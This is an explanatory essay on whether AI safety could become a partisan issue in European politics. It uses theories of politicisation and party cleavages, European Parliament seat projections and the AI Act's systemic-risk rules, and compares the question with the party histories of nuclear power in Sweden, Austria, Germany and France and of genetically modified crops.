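# Will AI safety become a partisan issue in European politics?

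## What it would mean for AI safety to become a partisan issue

AI safety is the work of preventing severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, whether people misuse it or it slips out of human control. In Europe it has mostly been a matter for officials, researchers and a few interested legislators. Whether parties will come to oppose one another over it, as they do over taxes or immigration, became a practical question in the autumn of 2026. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reported that in September Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission (the EU's executive), called for pacing the development of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Soares's *European Parliament Divided on How to Govern AI At Home and Abroad* (2026) described an October debate in which several members likened AI's potential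 risks to those of nuclear weapons, while others disagreed about whether safeguards or European industry should come first. On 1 December, Euronews' *OpenAI and Anthropic call for limits on super intelligent AI* (2026) reported a similar call from two of the leading American developers. Every party in Europe can now endorse or attack the calls for restraint from the Commission's president and the companies.

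### Politicised and partisan

Political scientists call it politicisation when an issue becomes a matter of open political conflict. Most of their work on it concerns European integration, which governments once settled among themselves and voters now argue about. In 2011 Pieter de Wilde defined it as a growing polarisation of opinions, interests or values, together with a growing effort to press them publicly on EU policymakers. Later work on the EU separates three components. The first is attention, meaning how much parties, newspapers and voters talk about the issue. The second is the number of participants, which grows when opposition parties, unions, churches and protesters join the ministers and lobbyists who dealt with the issue before. The third is the distance between positions, which grows as they move further apart and fewer people remain undecided in the middle.

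All three have to rise. An earthquake gets a lot of attention, but there is no distance between positions because everyone agrees it is bad. In a bitter dispute among a dozen specialists on a committee, positions can be far apart, but almost nobody else is following it.

In *Politicizing Europe in the national electoral arena*, Hutter and Grande (2014) built a multidimensional index of politicisation and applied it to national election campaigns in Austria, Britain, France, Germany and Switzerland from the 1970s to 2010. They found that European integration had become politicised by two paths, one dominated by populist radical right parties and one driven by ordinary conflict between mainstream parties in government and opposition. On both paths, disputes over membership were important and politicians argued in terms of culture and identity. People thinking about AI tend to overlook the second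 path, in which an issue can become politicised without any radical party, simply because the opposition wants to use it to attack the government. The study stops in 2010 and leaves out Central and Eastern Europe, so it is more useful for understanding how issues become politicised than for estimating how often they do.

People can fight intensely over an issue without dividing along party lines, which makes it politicised but not partisan. Britain's 2016 referendum on leaving the EU was intensely contested, yet Conservative ministers campaigned on both sides. Something similar could happen with AI. Developers, unions, security services and campaigners might fight for years over limits on frontier models, with legislators from every party in each camp.

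### Three tests

Politicisation comes in degrees, so "partisan" needs a cut-off. An issue counts as partisan when it passes three tests: attention, distance and sorting. The number of participants is not a separate test, because a fight between parties already involves a wide public.

The attention test requires that AI risk, as distinct from AI in general, take up at least 1 per cent of what parties say in manifestos or plenary debates. Suppose the manifestos in an election total 2,000 sentences, of which 60 mention AI. Of those, 25 promise data centres and money for start-ups, 20 deal with schools, nine with faked videos and six with catastrophic misuse or loss of control. AI in general takes up 3 per cent of the text, but AI risk takes up only 0.3 per cent, so it fails the test, which would require 20 sentences. The 1 per cent threshold is a convention and a low one, but parties are hardly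 fighting elections on a subject that falls below it.

AI safety passes the distance test only if party families (parties in different countries with a shared ideology, such as greens or social democrats) take opposed positions on binding safety rules. The rules must be binding because almost any party will sign a declaration in favour of human-centred AI, which commits it to nothing. Suppose ten parliaments vote on the same bill, which bars companies from releasing a frontier model until a public inspector has tested it. If greens and social democrats vote for it nearly everywhere and conservatives and the radical right vote against it, AI safety passes the distance test. If the conservatives also want compulsory testing and object only to the deadline or to who pays, AI safety fails the test, even if the debate is heated.

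AI safety passes the sorting test if voters' views on those rules follow the party they support. A survey might ask whether a public agency should have the power to stop the release of a dangerous model. If 72 per cent of green voters and 69 per cent of conservative voters say yes, the issue fails the test. If the figures are 80 and 35, it probably passes. However, green voters are generally younger and better educated than conservative ones and might differ for that reason alone, so the gap must also appear among voters of the same age and schooling.

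### The lines along which European parties divide

If parties come to oppose one another over AI safety, they will probably divide along existing lines. European party systems rest on cleavages, lasting social divisions that organise party competition, such as class, religion or attitudes to national sovereignty. Hooghe and Marks (2024), in *How does the education cleavage stack up against classic cleavages*, measure a cleavage by how far a party over-represents a group with a distinct social characteristic.

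The oldest political division still active is the economic one between left and right, over taxation, redistribution and the role of government. The second is cultural. Political scientists call it GAL–TAN, for green, alternative and libertarian against traditional, authoritarian and nationalist. Hooghe and Marks find that education now shapes the vote for parties at both ends in Western Europe, and that these parties' electorates are as socially distinctive as those of social democratic parties in the 1950s. Centre-left and centre-right parties no longer have such distinctive electorates. An issue that became part of GAL–TAN would therefore involve the voters with the strongest social ties to their parties, and might be hard to separate from that division.

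A third line sets European integration against national sovereignty. *Cleavage Theory* (Marks, Attewell and colleagues, 2021) traces it to the reforms of the 1990s, which exposed national states to foreign commerce, migration and the rulings of international bodies. One camp welcomes that openness and the supranational institutions that come with it, and the other wants national governments to have more control over what comes from outside. This line overlaps heavily with GAL–TAN, since nationalists sit at the TAN end. The last line, between government and opposition, is not tied to any ideology and moves at every election.

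AI safety does not obviously belong to any one political camp. Binding duties on very large companies sound like a cause for the economic left. Suspicion of a risky technology suits the greens, but traditionalists who dislike machines replacing human judgement have as much reason to be suspicious. A nationalist might oppose an enforcement office in Brussels and still want strict rules at home. Once a minister signs a safety law, opposition parties have a reason to dislike it, whatever their philosophy.

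The party families grew out of the older cleavages. *Political Parties and the Structure of Political Conflict* describes the model of Seymour Martin Lipset and Stein Rokkan (1967), in which regionalists, Christian democrats, liberals and socialists each mobilised against the ruling order of their day. Scholars use these families to classify parties. In the European Parliament, related parties also form official groups, which have staff and a voting line. The Institut Delors (2026), a French think tank, counts more than 200 national parties there, so the groups match the families only loosely. The seat numbers below come from Müller (2026), *European Parliament seat projection (December 2026)*.

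| Group | Main party family | A member party | Seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Left | Radical left | La France insoumise | 45 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | Greens, regionalists | Alliance 90/The Greens (Germany) | 53 |
| Socialists and Democrats (S&D) | Social democrats | SPD (Germany) | 135 |
| Renew Europe | Liberals | Renaissance (France) | 78 |
| European People's Party (EPP) | Christian democrats, conservatives | CDU (Germany) | 185 |
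| European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) | National conservatives | Brothers of Italy | 84 |
| Patriots for Europe | Radical right | National Rally (France) | 86 |
| Europe of Sovereign Nations | Radical right | AfD (Germany) | 27 |
| Non-attached | None | | 27 |

The EPP would decide a partisan vote on AI. A majority of the Parliament's 720 seats is 361, and the four groups to the EPP's left have only 311 between them. The EPP has 398 with the Socialists and Renew, and 382 with the three groups to its right. It can therefore choose its majority, provided its own members and its partners turn up and vote together, though both margins are small. The EPP has already sided with the Patriots and Europe of Sovereign Nations in one vote, with the ECR's backing, according to the Institut Delors. In November 2026 the Socialists and Renew suspended coalition talks after the EPP had again sided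 with the far right (Euronews, *S&D and Renew suspend coalition talks with the EPP*, 2026).

### How a new issue enters party competition

Voters tend to trust one party most on a given issue, which political scientists call issue ownership. Greens own the environment in much of Western Europe, and conservatives often own crime. Parties tend to campaign on the issues they own and avoid the others. AI safety has no clear owner yet. Greens could claim it as another case of industry neglecting the public interest, and conservatives could claim it as a matter of national security.

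Large established parties often avoid an awkward new issue because it may split their own voters. This leaves an opening for an issue entrepreneur, a party that takes up a neglected issue to win votes from established parties. In *Cleavage Theory Meets Europe's Crises*, Hooghe and Marks (2017) argue that established parties are inflexible in their programmes, so party systems change through the rise of other parties. If they are right, a truly new division over AI is more likely to come from a rising party than from a change of position by the big Christian democratic or social democratic parties. But their evidence comes from immigration, European integration and trade, which affected people's lives for decades before party systems changed.

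Most voters have no settled opinion on how a regulator should test a frontier model. On questions like that, they rely on party cues, which are signals from a party they trust about what to think on an unfamiliar issue. Cues connect the distance test to the sorting test, because supporters of different parties have nothing to sort by when party leaders agree or keep quiet. If one leader calls safety rules a job-killer and another calls them common sense, opinion can quickly separate along party lines, even among people who have never read the law.

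The least dramatic way for AI safety to become partisan is absorption, in which parties treat a new issue as another instance of an old division. Goldmann and Weissenbach found something close to this for AI in the 2024 European elections, drawing on manifestos from five countries and interviews with members of the European Parliament. *New Issue, Old Topics?* (2025), a summary of their chapter by the German research institute CAIS, reports that AI was not a prominent campaign issue and that it reinforced existing divides. Parties on the left stressed regulation and social effects, parties on the right stressed economic opportunity, and all of them accepted general principles such as transparency. These findings concern AI as a whole and predate the debates of 2026. *AI in party competition* (Koenig, 2025) also raises the question of whether AI is a single issue, given how many policy areas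 it touches. If it isn't, parties may absorb it piece by piece, and they may divide differently over safety than over jobs.

### AI safety among other worries about AI

AI safety is about a narrow set of severe dangers, in which a model helps someone make a biological weapon or cripple a power grid, or a system acts outside human control. Most political argument about AI in Europe is about other issues, such as fundamental rights (whether a hiring program or a benefits system treats people fairly), jobs (who loses work and who gets the profit) and competitiveness (whether European firms can keep up with American and Chinese ones).

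A politician can hold any mixture of these views. In the October debate, the Swedish centre-right member Arba Kokalari told Greens and Socialists that they were living on a "different planet" for wanting more regulation while European developers fell behind, Soares reported. Axel Voss, a German member of the same EPP group, proposed international inspections modelled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency, with mandatory testing before AI systems reach the market. On AI safety itself, Voss was closer to the German Green Sergey Lagodinsky, who wanted an arms-control treaty for AI, than the clash over competitiveness would suggest. Two speakers' remarks don't establish the group's position, but they show how a dispute over industry can be mistaken for one over safety.

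The EU's main law on the subject, the AI Act of 2024, covers several of these concerns. It sorts AI systems into four levels of risk, bans nine practices, such as social scoring, and sets rules for high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants (European Commission, *AI Act*). Separate rules cover general-purpose models. All providers of these models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" have further duties. The law presumes systemic risk if a model's training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, a threshold the Commission is reviewing (European Commission, *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*). Under *Article 55*, these providers must evaluate their models, including by adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave),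 assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. The systemic risks include chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence and loss of control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to evaluate models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, 2026).

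Those heavier duties are the part of the Act that concerns AI safety proper, and enforcement against the makers of the most capable models began in August 2026, while other rules were postponed. The AI Omnibus, which simplified and amended the Act in July 2026, delayed the rules for certain high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those inside regulated products to August 2028, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). On 24 August the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sent model providers its first formal requests for information, with additional questions about Article 55 for those whose models carry systemic risk, as Mätzler reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A member of parliament who voted to lighten the Act in 2026 was therefore voting mainly on CV-sorting software and medical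 devices, and a voter who tells a pollster that AI needs stricter rules may well have the same things in mind.

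## Nuclear power in European party politics

In the 1960s the large parties of Western Europe, left and right, mostly supported nuclear power because it promised cheap electricity and less dependence on imported fuel. In Sweden even environmentalists supported it, according to *The Will of the People?* (Holmberg and Hedberg, 2017). Over the next two decades, disputes over nuclear power brought down a Swedish government, kept a finished Austrian power station from opening and helped a new party enter the West German parliament. France had some of Europe's largest anti-nuclear protests, but its main parties continued to support nuclear power.

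*The Politics of Nuclear Energy in Western Europe* (Müller and Thurner, 2017) covers 16 countries over more than 60 years. It uses country case studies and statistical analysis to examine how voters' attitudes, protest movements, party competition and coalition formation affect one another. Coalitions changed nuclear policy in Sweden, Germany and France, but people thinking about AI tend to leave them out.

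### Sweden

Nuclear power became a partisan issue in Sweden when the Centre Party, which had agrarian roots, turned against it. The issue had not been politically contentious until the early 1970s, according to the company history of Vattenfall, the state-owned utility. In 1973 Hannes Alfvén, a Nobel laureate in physics, urged the party's conference to reconsider nuclear power. He helped convince the party's leader, Thorbjörn Fälldin, that it was unacceptable, according to the Laka Foundation, a documentation centre in Amsterdam. In 1975 parliament approved one or two reactors in addition to the 11 it had already agreed to. The Social Democrats, Liberals and Conservatives supported the bill, while the Centre and the Communists opposed it, so both sides included parties from the economic left and right.

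Thorbjörn Fälldin, leader of Sweden's Centre Party, campaigned against new reactors in 1976, and the Social Democrats lost office after four decades in power. But the Centre's vote share slipped from 25.1 to 24.1 per cent, and Fälldin became prime minister only by forming a coalition with the Liberals and Conservatives, who both wanted more reactors. The coalition collapsed over nuclear power in October 1978. A minority Liberal cabinet then relied on the Social Democrats and Conservatives to pass a cautious expansion, and in the 1979 election the Centre fell to 18.1 per cent. The Centre had acted as an issue entrepreneur is supposed to, but it had to govern with parties that disagreed with it on the issue it had raised.

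After a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979, Sweden's Social Democrats accepted a referendum on nuclear power, which they had resisted. Swedes voted on 23 March 1980 on three options. The first two would allow up to 12 reactors and close them later, and the second added public ownership. The third would stop expansion and close the six working reactors within ten years. The Conservatives supported the first option, which won 18.9 per cent of the vote. The Social Democrats and Liberals supported the second, which won 39.1 per cent, and the Centre and the Communists supported the third, which won 38.7 per cent. Folkkampanjen, which campaigned for the third option and lost, says that the Social Democrats added a second "slow stop" to split the vote. The ballot did lack an option for keeping nuclear power permanently. Parliament then set 2010 as the end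 date for nuclear power.

The phase-out did not happen on schedule. Sweden closed the two reactors at Barsebäck in 1999 and 2005. In 2009 the Centre dropped its opposition in a deal with its three centre-right partners, and in June 2010 parliament voted by 174 to 172 to let companies replace old reactors. A coalition of Social Democrats and Greens adopted a more restrictive policy from 2014. The right-wing government that took office in 2022 removed the limit of ten reactors from January 2024, and parliament approved state loans and price guarantees for new ones in May 2025.

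Swedish voters' views on nuclear power also now clearly follow left and right, whereas in the mid-1970s people on both sides were about equally likely to support it, according to *Kärnkraftsopinionens ideologiska förankring* (roughly, "the ideological anchoring of opinion on nuclear power"; Holmberg and Rönnerstrand 2025). The public as a whole has become more favourable. In the University of Gothenburg's national surveys, the share who wanted to phase out nuclear power fell from 73 per cent in 1987 to 32 per cent in 2025, while the share who wanted to keep using it rose from 17 to 52 per cent (Rönnerstrand 2026, *Ännu ett energival*, "yet another energy election"). In an industry-linked poll from October 2025, only 5 per cent favoured closing plants by political decision (Analysis Group 2026, *Stable support for Swedish nuclear power*). The gap between 5 and 32 per cent probably comes from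 the wording, since many people who want an eventual phase-out would let existing reactors run until they wear out.

### Austria

Austria's parliament voted unanimously to order the country's first nuclear power station, and construction began at Zwentendorf, on the Danube near Vienna, in 1972. In 1976 the government started a campaign to inform the public about the benefits and safety of nuclear power, but the campaign led to public argument, with large demonstrations in 1977. The station was complete by 1978, and the Social Democratic chancellor, Bruno Kreisky, put its opening to a referendum.

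The trade union federation supported opening the plant. The conservative People's Party had supported nuclear power, and its business wing still did, but its leaders opposed opening this plant under this government. Kreisky then hinted that he might resign if he lost, which gave conservatives a reason to vote no whatever they thought of nuclear power. On 5 November 1978, 50.47 per cent voted no, a margin of 30,068 votes out of almost 3.2 million.

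Kreisky stayed in office and won the next election. On 15 December 1978 parliament banned nuclear power generation, and attempts to reverse the ban subsided after the Chernobyl accident. In 1997 parliament unanimously reaffirmed its anti-nuclear position, and in 1999 it wrote the ban into constitutional law. The subtitle of *Austria* (2017), a chapter in Müller and Thurner's volume, describes this as a path from "party competition accident" to "state doctrine".

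This is the path between government and opposition that Hutter and Grande found for European integration. One party saw a chance to hurt the chancellor, though the parties did not hold fundamentally opposed views on nuclear power, and the resulting policy has outlasted the politicians involved. The result of a referendum or confidence vote on an AI law could similarly depend more on the prime minister's popularity than on the law's contents.

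### Germany

West German opposition to nuclear power began locally. In 1975 protesters occupied the site of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, and the plant was never built. *The Political Construction of the Nuclear Energy Issue* (Koopmans and Duyvendak, 1995) describes how French activists, whose movement was then stronger, took part. In the Bundestag, the federal parliament, Social Democrats, Christian Democrats and Liberals all supported nuclear power, so its opponents had no party to vote for. Activists from the anti-nuclear, environmental and peace movements founded the Greens in January 1980. In March 1983 the party won 5.6 per cent of the vote, just above the 5 per cent threshold, and entered the Bundestag.

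The Social Democrats (SPD) had expanded nuclear power under Chancellor Helmut Schmidt. After losing office in 1982, they no longer had to defend that policy, and the Greens were competing for their younger voters. By 1984 they opposed a spent-fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf in Bavaria. On 26 April 1986, a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine. The SPD government of North Rhine-Westphalia refused to license a new type of reactor at Kalkar, and in August the party's congress in Nuremberg called for an end to nuclear power within ten years. Some state branches of the Liberals opposed the Wackersdorf plant, and the Christian Democratic federal president, Richard von Weizsäcker, expressed doubts about nuclear energy.

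Chernobyl hastened this change, but most of the conditions for it already existed. Less than a month before the accident, 80,000 people demonstrated at Wackersdorf.

After winning the 1998 federal election, Germany's SPD and Greens negotiated a nuclear phase-out with the power companies in 2000. A 2002 law banned new plants and limited how much more electricity each existing one could generate, based on a working life of about 32 years. In the autumn of 2010, Angela Merkel's coalition of Christian Democrats and Liberals extended the plants' working lives by an average of 12 years. On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Within days Merkel took the oldest reactors offline. On 27 March her party lost Baden-Württemberg, which it had governed since 1953, to a coalition led by the Greens. On 30 June the Bundestag voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor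 by the end of 2022. The main opponents were the Left Party, who wanted a faster phase-out.

For a decade the German parties hardly differed on the nuclear phase-out law. Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022 and the gas shortage that followed reopened the issue within the governing coalition. The Liberals wanted to run the last three reactors for longer, and the Greens did not. The chancellor, Olaf Scholz, allowed a few more months, and the reactors closed on 15 April 2023.

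### France

France began its huge reactor-building programme in 1974 under a Gaullist prime minister, Pierre Messmer. The Communists supported it, as did the CGT, the country's largest union federation, which was close to them. The Socialists were more hesitant, but after taking office in 1981 they kept the programme and cancelled one contested site, at Plogoff in Brittany. They allowed local referendums on nuclear projects but let regional authorities overrule the results. France's anti-nuclear movement, the strongest in Europe in the late 1970s, shrank to almost nothing.

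According to *Nuclear Politics in France* (Brouard and Guinaudeau, 2017), French public opinion was consistently more against nuclear power than for it, but the governing parties agreed on the policy, so the issue hardly came up at elections. The Greens, founded in 1984, were the first relevant party to oppose nuclear power, and they gave it more space in their manifestos than any other party did. As they became a possible partner for the Socialists, nuclear power began to divide left from right.

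The clearest case came in France after the Fukushima accident. In November 2011 the Socialists, who needed Green support, agreed to close 24 reactors and cut nuclear power from about 75 to 50 per cent of electricity by 2025. The conservative UMP attacked the deal. Less than a year after the accident, French public support for nuclear power had risen. *A Campaign Effect* (Brouard, Gougou and colleagues, 2013) uses surveys, media coverage and manifestos to trace the rise to the 2012 presidential campaign. The parties fought over nuclear power more than ever before, and the UMP and the industry reframed the debate.

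The Fukushima accident ended the conflict over nuclear power between Germany's main parties but started one in France. The French case shows how strong party cues can be. Many voters who had watched three reactors melt down on television still moved towards nuclear power once the party they trusted defended it.

### Why the countries differed

The best-known explanation is institutional. *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (Kitschelt, 1986) argues that similar anti-nuclear movements in France, Sweden, the United States and West Germany used different tactics and achieved different things because their states differed in how open they were to new demands and how well they could carry out decisions. States are more open when they have many parties, a strong legislature and regular contact between interest groups and officials. They can carry out decisions more easily when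 power is centralised and courts rarely interfere.

| | Strong capacity to carry out policy | Weak capacity |
|---|---|---|
| **Open to new demands** | Sweden | United States |
| **Closed to new demands** | France | West Germany |

Swedish opponents of nuclear power could work through a party in parliament, and they won a change in policy. French opponents had little political access, protest became confrontational, and the state built the reactors anyway. West German opponents also found the national parties closed to them, but they could use courts, state governments and site occupations to cause long delays. The courts mattered less than people often assume. Kitschelt notes that by 1986, appeals courts in West Germany and the United States had not permanently revoked a single nuclear licence.

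However, nuclear politics sometimes changed faster than institutions do. France had much the same constitution in 2011 as in 1981, but its parties behaved quite differently. Kolb also objects, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, that studies in this tradition usually compare four countries or fewer, often the same four, and leave out public opinion and conflict among elites. Kolb compared 18 countries in the period before Chernobyl and found that institutions still mattered, but so did public opinion, divisions among elites and how achievable a movement's goal was. It is easier to stop a country from starting a nuclear programme, as Danish campaigners did, than to make it abandon reactors it has already paid for.

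Koopmans and Duyvendak examined whether public opinion drives policy by comparing two surveys in eight countries with the share of each country's nuclear programme planned in 1974 that was in place by 1988. A positive opinion figure means that more people found the risks unacceptable than found nuclear power worthwhile.

| Country | Opinion balance 1978 | Opinion balance 1987 | Share of 1974 plan in place by 1988 |
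|---|---|---|---|
| Belgium | +12 | +6 | 132% |
| France | +2 | −3 | 103% |
| Switzerland | −2 | +10 | 84% |
| West Germany | +11 | +19 | 72% |
| United Kingdom | −32 | +1 | 44% |
| Netherlands | +26 | +27 | 11% |
| Denmark | −3 | +49 | 0% |
| Italy | −24 | +46 | 0% |

(The Swiss figures come from referendums in 1979 and 1990.) In 1978 the French and Belgians were more sceptical of nuclear power than the Danes and Italians, but France and Belgium built more nuclear capacity than they had planned. Koopmans and Duyvendak conclude that opinion followed policy, because people came to accept reactors that looked inevitable but came to see them as a problem that politics could solve where programmes stalled.

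I would hold on to this finding only loosely.

This evidence comes from only eight countries and two surveys, the second conducted a year after Chernobyl. Italy also fits the pattern poorly, because its government gave up its reactors only after voters turned against them in a referendum in November 1987.

Müller and Thurner's project gives public opinion a larger role. *Comparative Phasing-Out Nuclear Energy*, a summary by MZES, the Mannheim research centre that hosted the project, reports that opinion was an important driver of nuclear policy but that politicians kept a good deal of freedom in the critical decisions. *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a comparative chapter in the project's volume, adds that neither a critical public nor large protests were enough to change policy. Brouard and Guinaudeau's *Policy beyond politics?* (2014) offers a way to reconcile these results. In its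 French data, opinion affected policy only when parties had a reason to politicise the issue. The reason could be a new competitor, as for the SPD in the 1980s, or a coalition partner, as for the French Socialists in 2011.

Koopmans and Duyvendak counted anti-nuclear protests in one national newspaper each in West Germany, France, the Netherlands and Switzerland. After Chernobyl, protests surged in West Germany, grew modestly in Switzerland and barely changed in the other two. The Dutch government, facing an election within weeks, postponed its decision on new reactors, which left opponents with little to protest against. The fallout does not explain these differences, because in the first weeks nobody could tell which countries it would hit hardest. Official advice differed even between the two ends of a bridge over the Rhine, where the German authorities told children to keep off the grass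 while the French authorities said lettuces were harmless.

### Why the divide was more cultural than economic

Nuclear power did not unite the left against big business or the right against state planning, though economic ideology gave each side a reason to oppose it. Conservatives liked the growth, and much of the labour movement liked the jobs and cheap electricity. Social Democratic governments in Sweden, Austria and West Germany built reactors with union support, and Gaullist governments in France built them with Communist support. The Swedish Communists, however, opposed nuclear power.

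Opponents of nuclear power objected to its effects on nature, the influence of distant experts, secrecy and the police powers that a plutonium economy might need. German activists called the state they feared the *Atomstaat*, or nuclear state. These concerns sit at the GAL (green, alternative, libertarian) end of the GAL–TAN scale, and the new green parties grew up around them. Not every opponent fit this pattern. Sweden's Centre Party also opposed nuclear power, but it spoke for farmers and small towns and was hardly libertarian.

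Since then, the cultural and economic divides have become more closely aligned. Greens usually govern with social democrats, so opposition to nuclear power has become part of what the left stands for, even for voters who care little about it. On the right, Holmberg, Karlsson and Rönnerstrand (2026) describe a new and fairly clear link in Sweden between support for nuclear power and nationalist ideas. If AI safety became a green cause, social democrats might also adopt it through coalition agreements.

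### The return of nuclear power, 2022–2026

Support for nuclear power has risen in every European country with comparable data as the debate has moved from risk to energy prices and supply, according to the Robert Schuman Foundation's *A return to grace for nuclear power in European public opinion?* (2023). In France, the rise began before the invasion of Ukraine and followed the elections of 2021 and 2022, according to *Ambivalence on Nuclear Energy*.

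Belgium passed a law to phase out nuclear power in 2003, under a coalition that included the Greens. Its parliament repealed the law on 15 May 2025 by 102 votes to eight, with 31 abstentions. The Flemish socialists were part of the government that proposed the repeal. Italians rejected nuclear power in referendums in 1987 and 2011, but in October 2025 Giorgia Meloni's cabinet approved a bill to prepare for its return and sent it to parliament.

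In Germany, the far-right AfD campaigned in 2025 for a return to nuclear power, while the Christian Democrats promised to examine whether the last reactors could restart. Their coalition agreement with the SPD left the idea out. In January 2026 the Christian Democratic chancellor, Friedrich Merz, called the nuclear phase-out a serious strategic mistake, but his government has no plan to undo it. Fifteen years after the 2011 vote to phase out nuclear power, the parties disagree again, mostly about a decision that would be very expensive to reverse.

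### Nuclear power on the three tests

Nuclear power passed the attention test at some elections but not others. In Sweden it dominated a campaign and then broke up a government, so it must have taken up far more than 1 per cent of what parties said. In France before 2011 it probably fell short for every party except the Greens. Exact shares are hard to find because the Manifesto Project, the main database of party programmes, has no separate category for nuclear power.

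Nuclear power passed the distance test only in part. Greens opposed it almost everywhere and conservatives usually supported it, but social democrats took different sides in different countries and decades. Sweden is the best-documented case of sorting. Voters there did not divide by left and right on nuclear power in the 1970s but clearly do now, half a century after the parties first disagreed about it. In France, opinion moved within months of a campaign. Nuclear power was therefore a partisan issue in Sweden and Germany for long periods, in France from 2011, and in Austria only briefly.

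AI in Europe resembles nuclear power around 1970 in that most parties want the technology, experts dominate the discussion, and governments worry about depending on foreign suppliers. The history of nuclear power suggests that such agreement can last for decades or end within three years, depending on whether a party sees an advantage in breaking it.

The comparison between nuclear power and AI safety is weaker when it comes to physical sites. The nuclear projects at Wyhl, Wackersdorf and Zwentendorf had local residents and planned opening dates, and a campaign could win by stopping one of them. Most frontier models come from companies in the United States and China, so European protesters have no comparable site to occupy. People who live near data centres tend to complain about electricity, water and noise, which have little to do with AI safety.

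Opponents of nuclear power in Germany had to found their own party because the existing ones ignored them. Opponents of AI today can turn to greens, the radical left or the radical right, all of which are looking for issues. A new anti-AI party is therefore less likely than the German case suggests, and existing parties are more likely to take up the cause.

It is less certain that AI differs from nuclear power in its accidents. An AI disaster might be a slow accumulation of cyberattacks with no clear author rather than a sudden event like a reactor explosion. But Chernobyl's radiation was also invisible to people in Western Europe, who learned about it from officials and journalists who contradicted one another. The reaction to a serious AI accident would probably vary by country, as it did after Chernobyl, and be strongest where campaigners and at least one large party were already active.

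The biggest difference may be that the parties fought over whether to have reactors at all, and much less over whether inspectors should check existing ones. No large party campaigned for unlicensed reactors. Politicians who want an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency are drawing on the less partisan part of this history. A demand to test frontier models before release resembles reactor licensing, which parties could support whatever they thought of nuclear power, while a demand to stop building the models resembles the nuclear phase-out, which divided the parties.

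## Genetically modified crops in European party politics

Genetically modified (GM) crops are plants whose DNA scientists have altered, often by inserting a gene from another species. Europeans have fought over them since 1996 in ministries, courts and supermarkets, and activists have torn up trial plots. But the conflict seldom set left against right. Greens, small farmers, Catholic conservatives and nationalists opposed the crops, while Spanish governments of both left and right let farmers grow them. Neither a left-wing nor a right-wing party gains much by making an issue its own when each side includes people from both left and right who joined for different reasons.

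### The backlash and the moratorium

In March 1996 British ministers admitted that a brain disease in cattle, BSE, had probably killed people who ate infected beef, after years of official assurances that beef was safe. That autumn the first shipments of American GM soybeans reached European ports, mixed with ordinary beans, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained them. In January 1997 the European Commission approved an insect-resistant GM maize over the objections of most member governments, and Austria and Luxembourg banned it within weeks. In April about 1.2 million Austrians, more than a fifth of the electorate, signed a petition against GM food, GM crops and patents on living things.

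After October 1998 the EU approved no new GM products for more than five years, although no law imposed a moratorium. In June 1999 the environment ministers of Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared that they would block approvals until the EU had rules on labelling and tracing, and the Commission did not try to force approvals through.

Directive 2001/18, adopted in March 2001, tightened the rules on releasing GM organisms. It required a fuller assessment of environmental risks, monitoring after release and public consultation, and it limited approvals to ten years. Two regulations in 2003 required companies to track GM ingredients through the supply chain and label them, except for accidental traces below 0.9 per cent. The moratorium ended in May 2004, when the Commission approved imports of a GM sweetcorn after ministers failed to agree.

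The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. Its panel found in 2006 that the moratorium had caused undue delay, and that six countries had banned EU-approved products without a proper risk assessment. It did not rule on whether GM crops were safe. The ruling had little political effect. When the Commission asked ministers in March 2009 to make Austria and Hungary lift their bans on growing GM maize, 22 of the 27 governments refused.

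### Why the opponents did so well

The food scares are the most familiar explanation for opposition to GM crops. Regulators had been wrong about the safety of beef, so people doubted them about GM soybeans. This explains when opposition arose better than where it was strongest. Britain had by far the most BSE, yet its government became one of the friendliest to GM crops, while Austria, which had hardly any, was among the most hostile.

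*Technological Revolution Meets Policy and the Market* (Bernauer and Meins, 2003) compares the EU with the United States and focuses on which groups could organise. European environmental and consumer groups could draw on public outrage, and they had many points of access to policymaking because the EU shares power between its institutions and national governments. Their campaigns also split the European industry, while American producers stayed united. European farmers, food processors and retailers had to worry about customers who might refuse GM food, whereas the biotechnology firms had a product to sell.

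Retailers matter even more in *Fighting for the Future of Food* (Schurman and Munro, 2010), a history of the activists and the companies they fought. A few supermarket chains dominated European food sales and competed on the reputation of their own brands. In Britain, the frozen-food chain Iceland removed GM ingredients from its own-brand products in 1998, and its larger rivals followed in 1999. After that, farmers had little reason to plant GM crops, whatever ministers decided. Campaigners got much of what they wanted without persuading a governing party.

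Tiberghien's *Competitive Governance and the Quest for Legitimacy in the EU* (2009) attributes the stricter rules of 2001 and 2003 to competition among EU institutions and national governments. Many people distrusted all of them, and each had a reason to go further than the others to look like the public's protector. This explains the rules better than consumer pressure does, since shoppers could already avoid GM food in many shops.

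Organic farmers and producers of GM-free food also had a financial reason to side with campaigners, because they would lose their price premium if GM material spread into their fields. In *Draft regulation on plants obtained by NGTs* (2026), European Coordination Via Campesina, a federation of small farmers, values the output of the organic and GM-free sectors at €160 billion. Economists call rules that protect such interests protectionist, and so did American exporters. But farmers were never united, and the main lobby for larger farms has tended to favour the technology.

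### A procedure that could not say yes or no

After 2004, disputes over individual crops went through a procedure in which governments almost never reached a decision. A company applies, the European Food Safety Authority assesses the risks, and the Commission proposes a decision to a committee of national officials. Approving or rejecting the proposal takes a qualified majority, which since 2014 has meant 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. If there is no qualified majority either way, an appeal committee votes. If that vote is also inconclusive, the decision returns to the Commission, which has usually approved the product.

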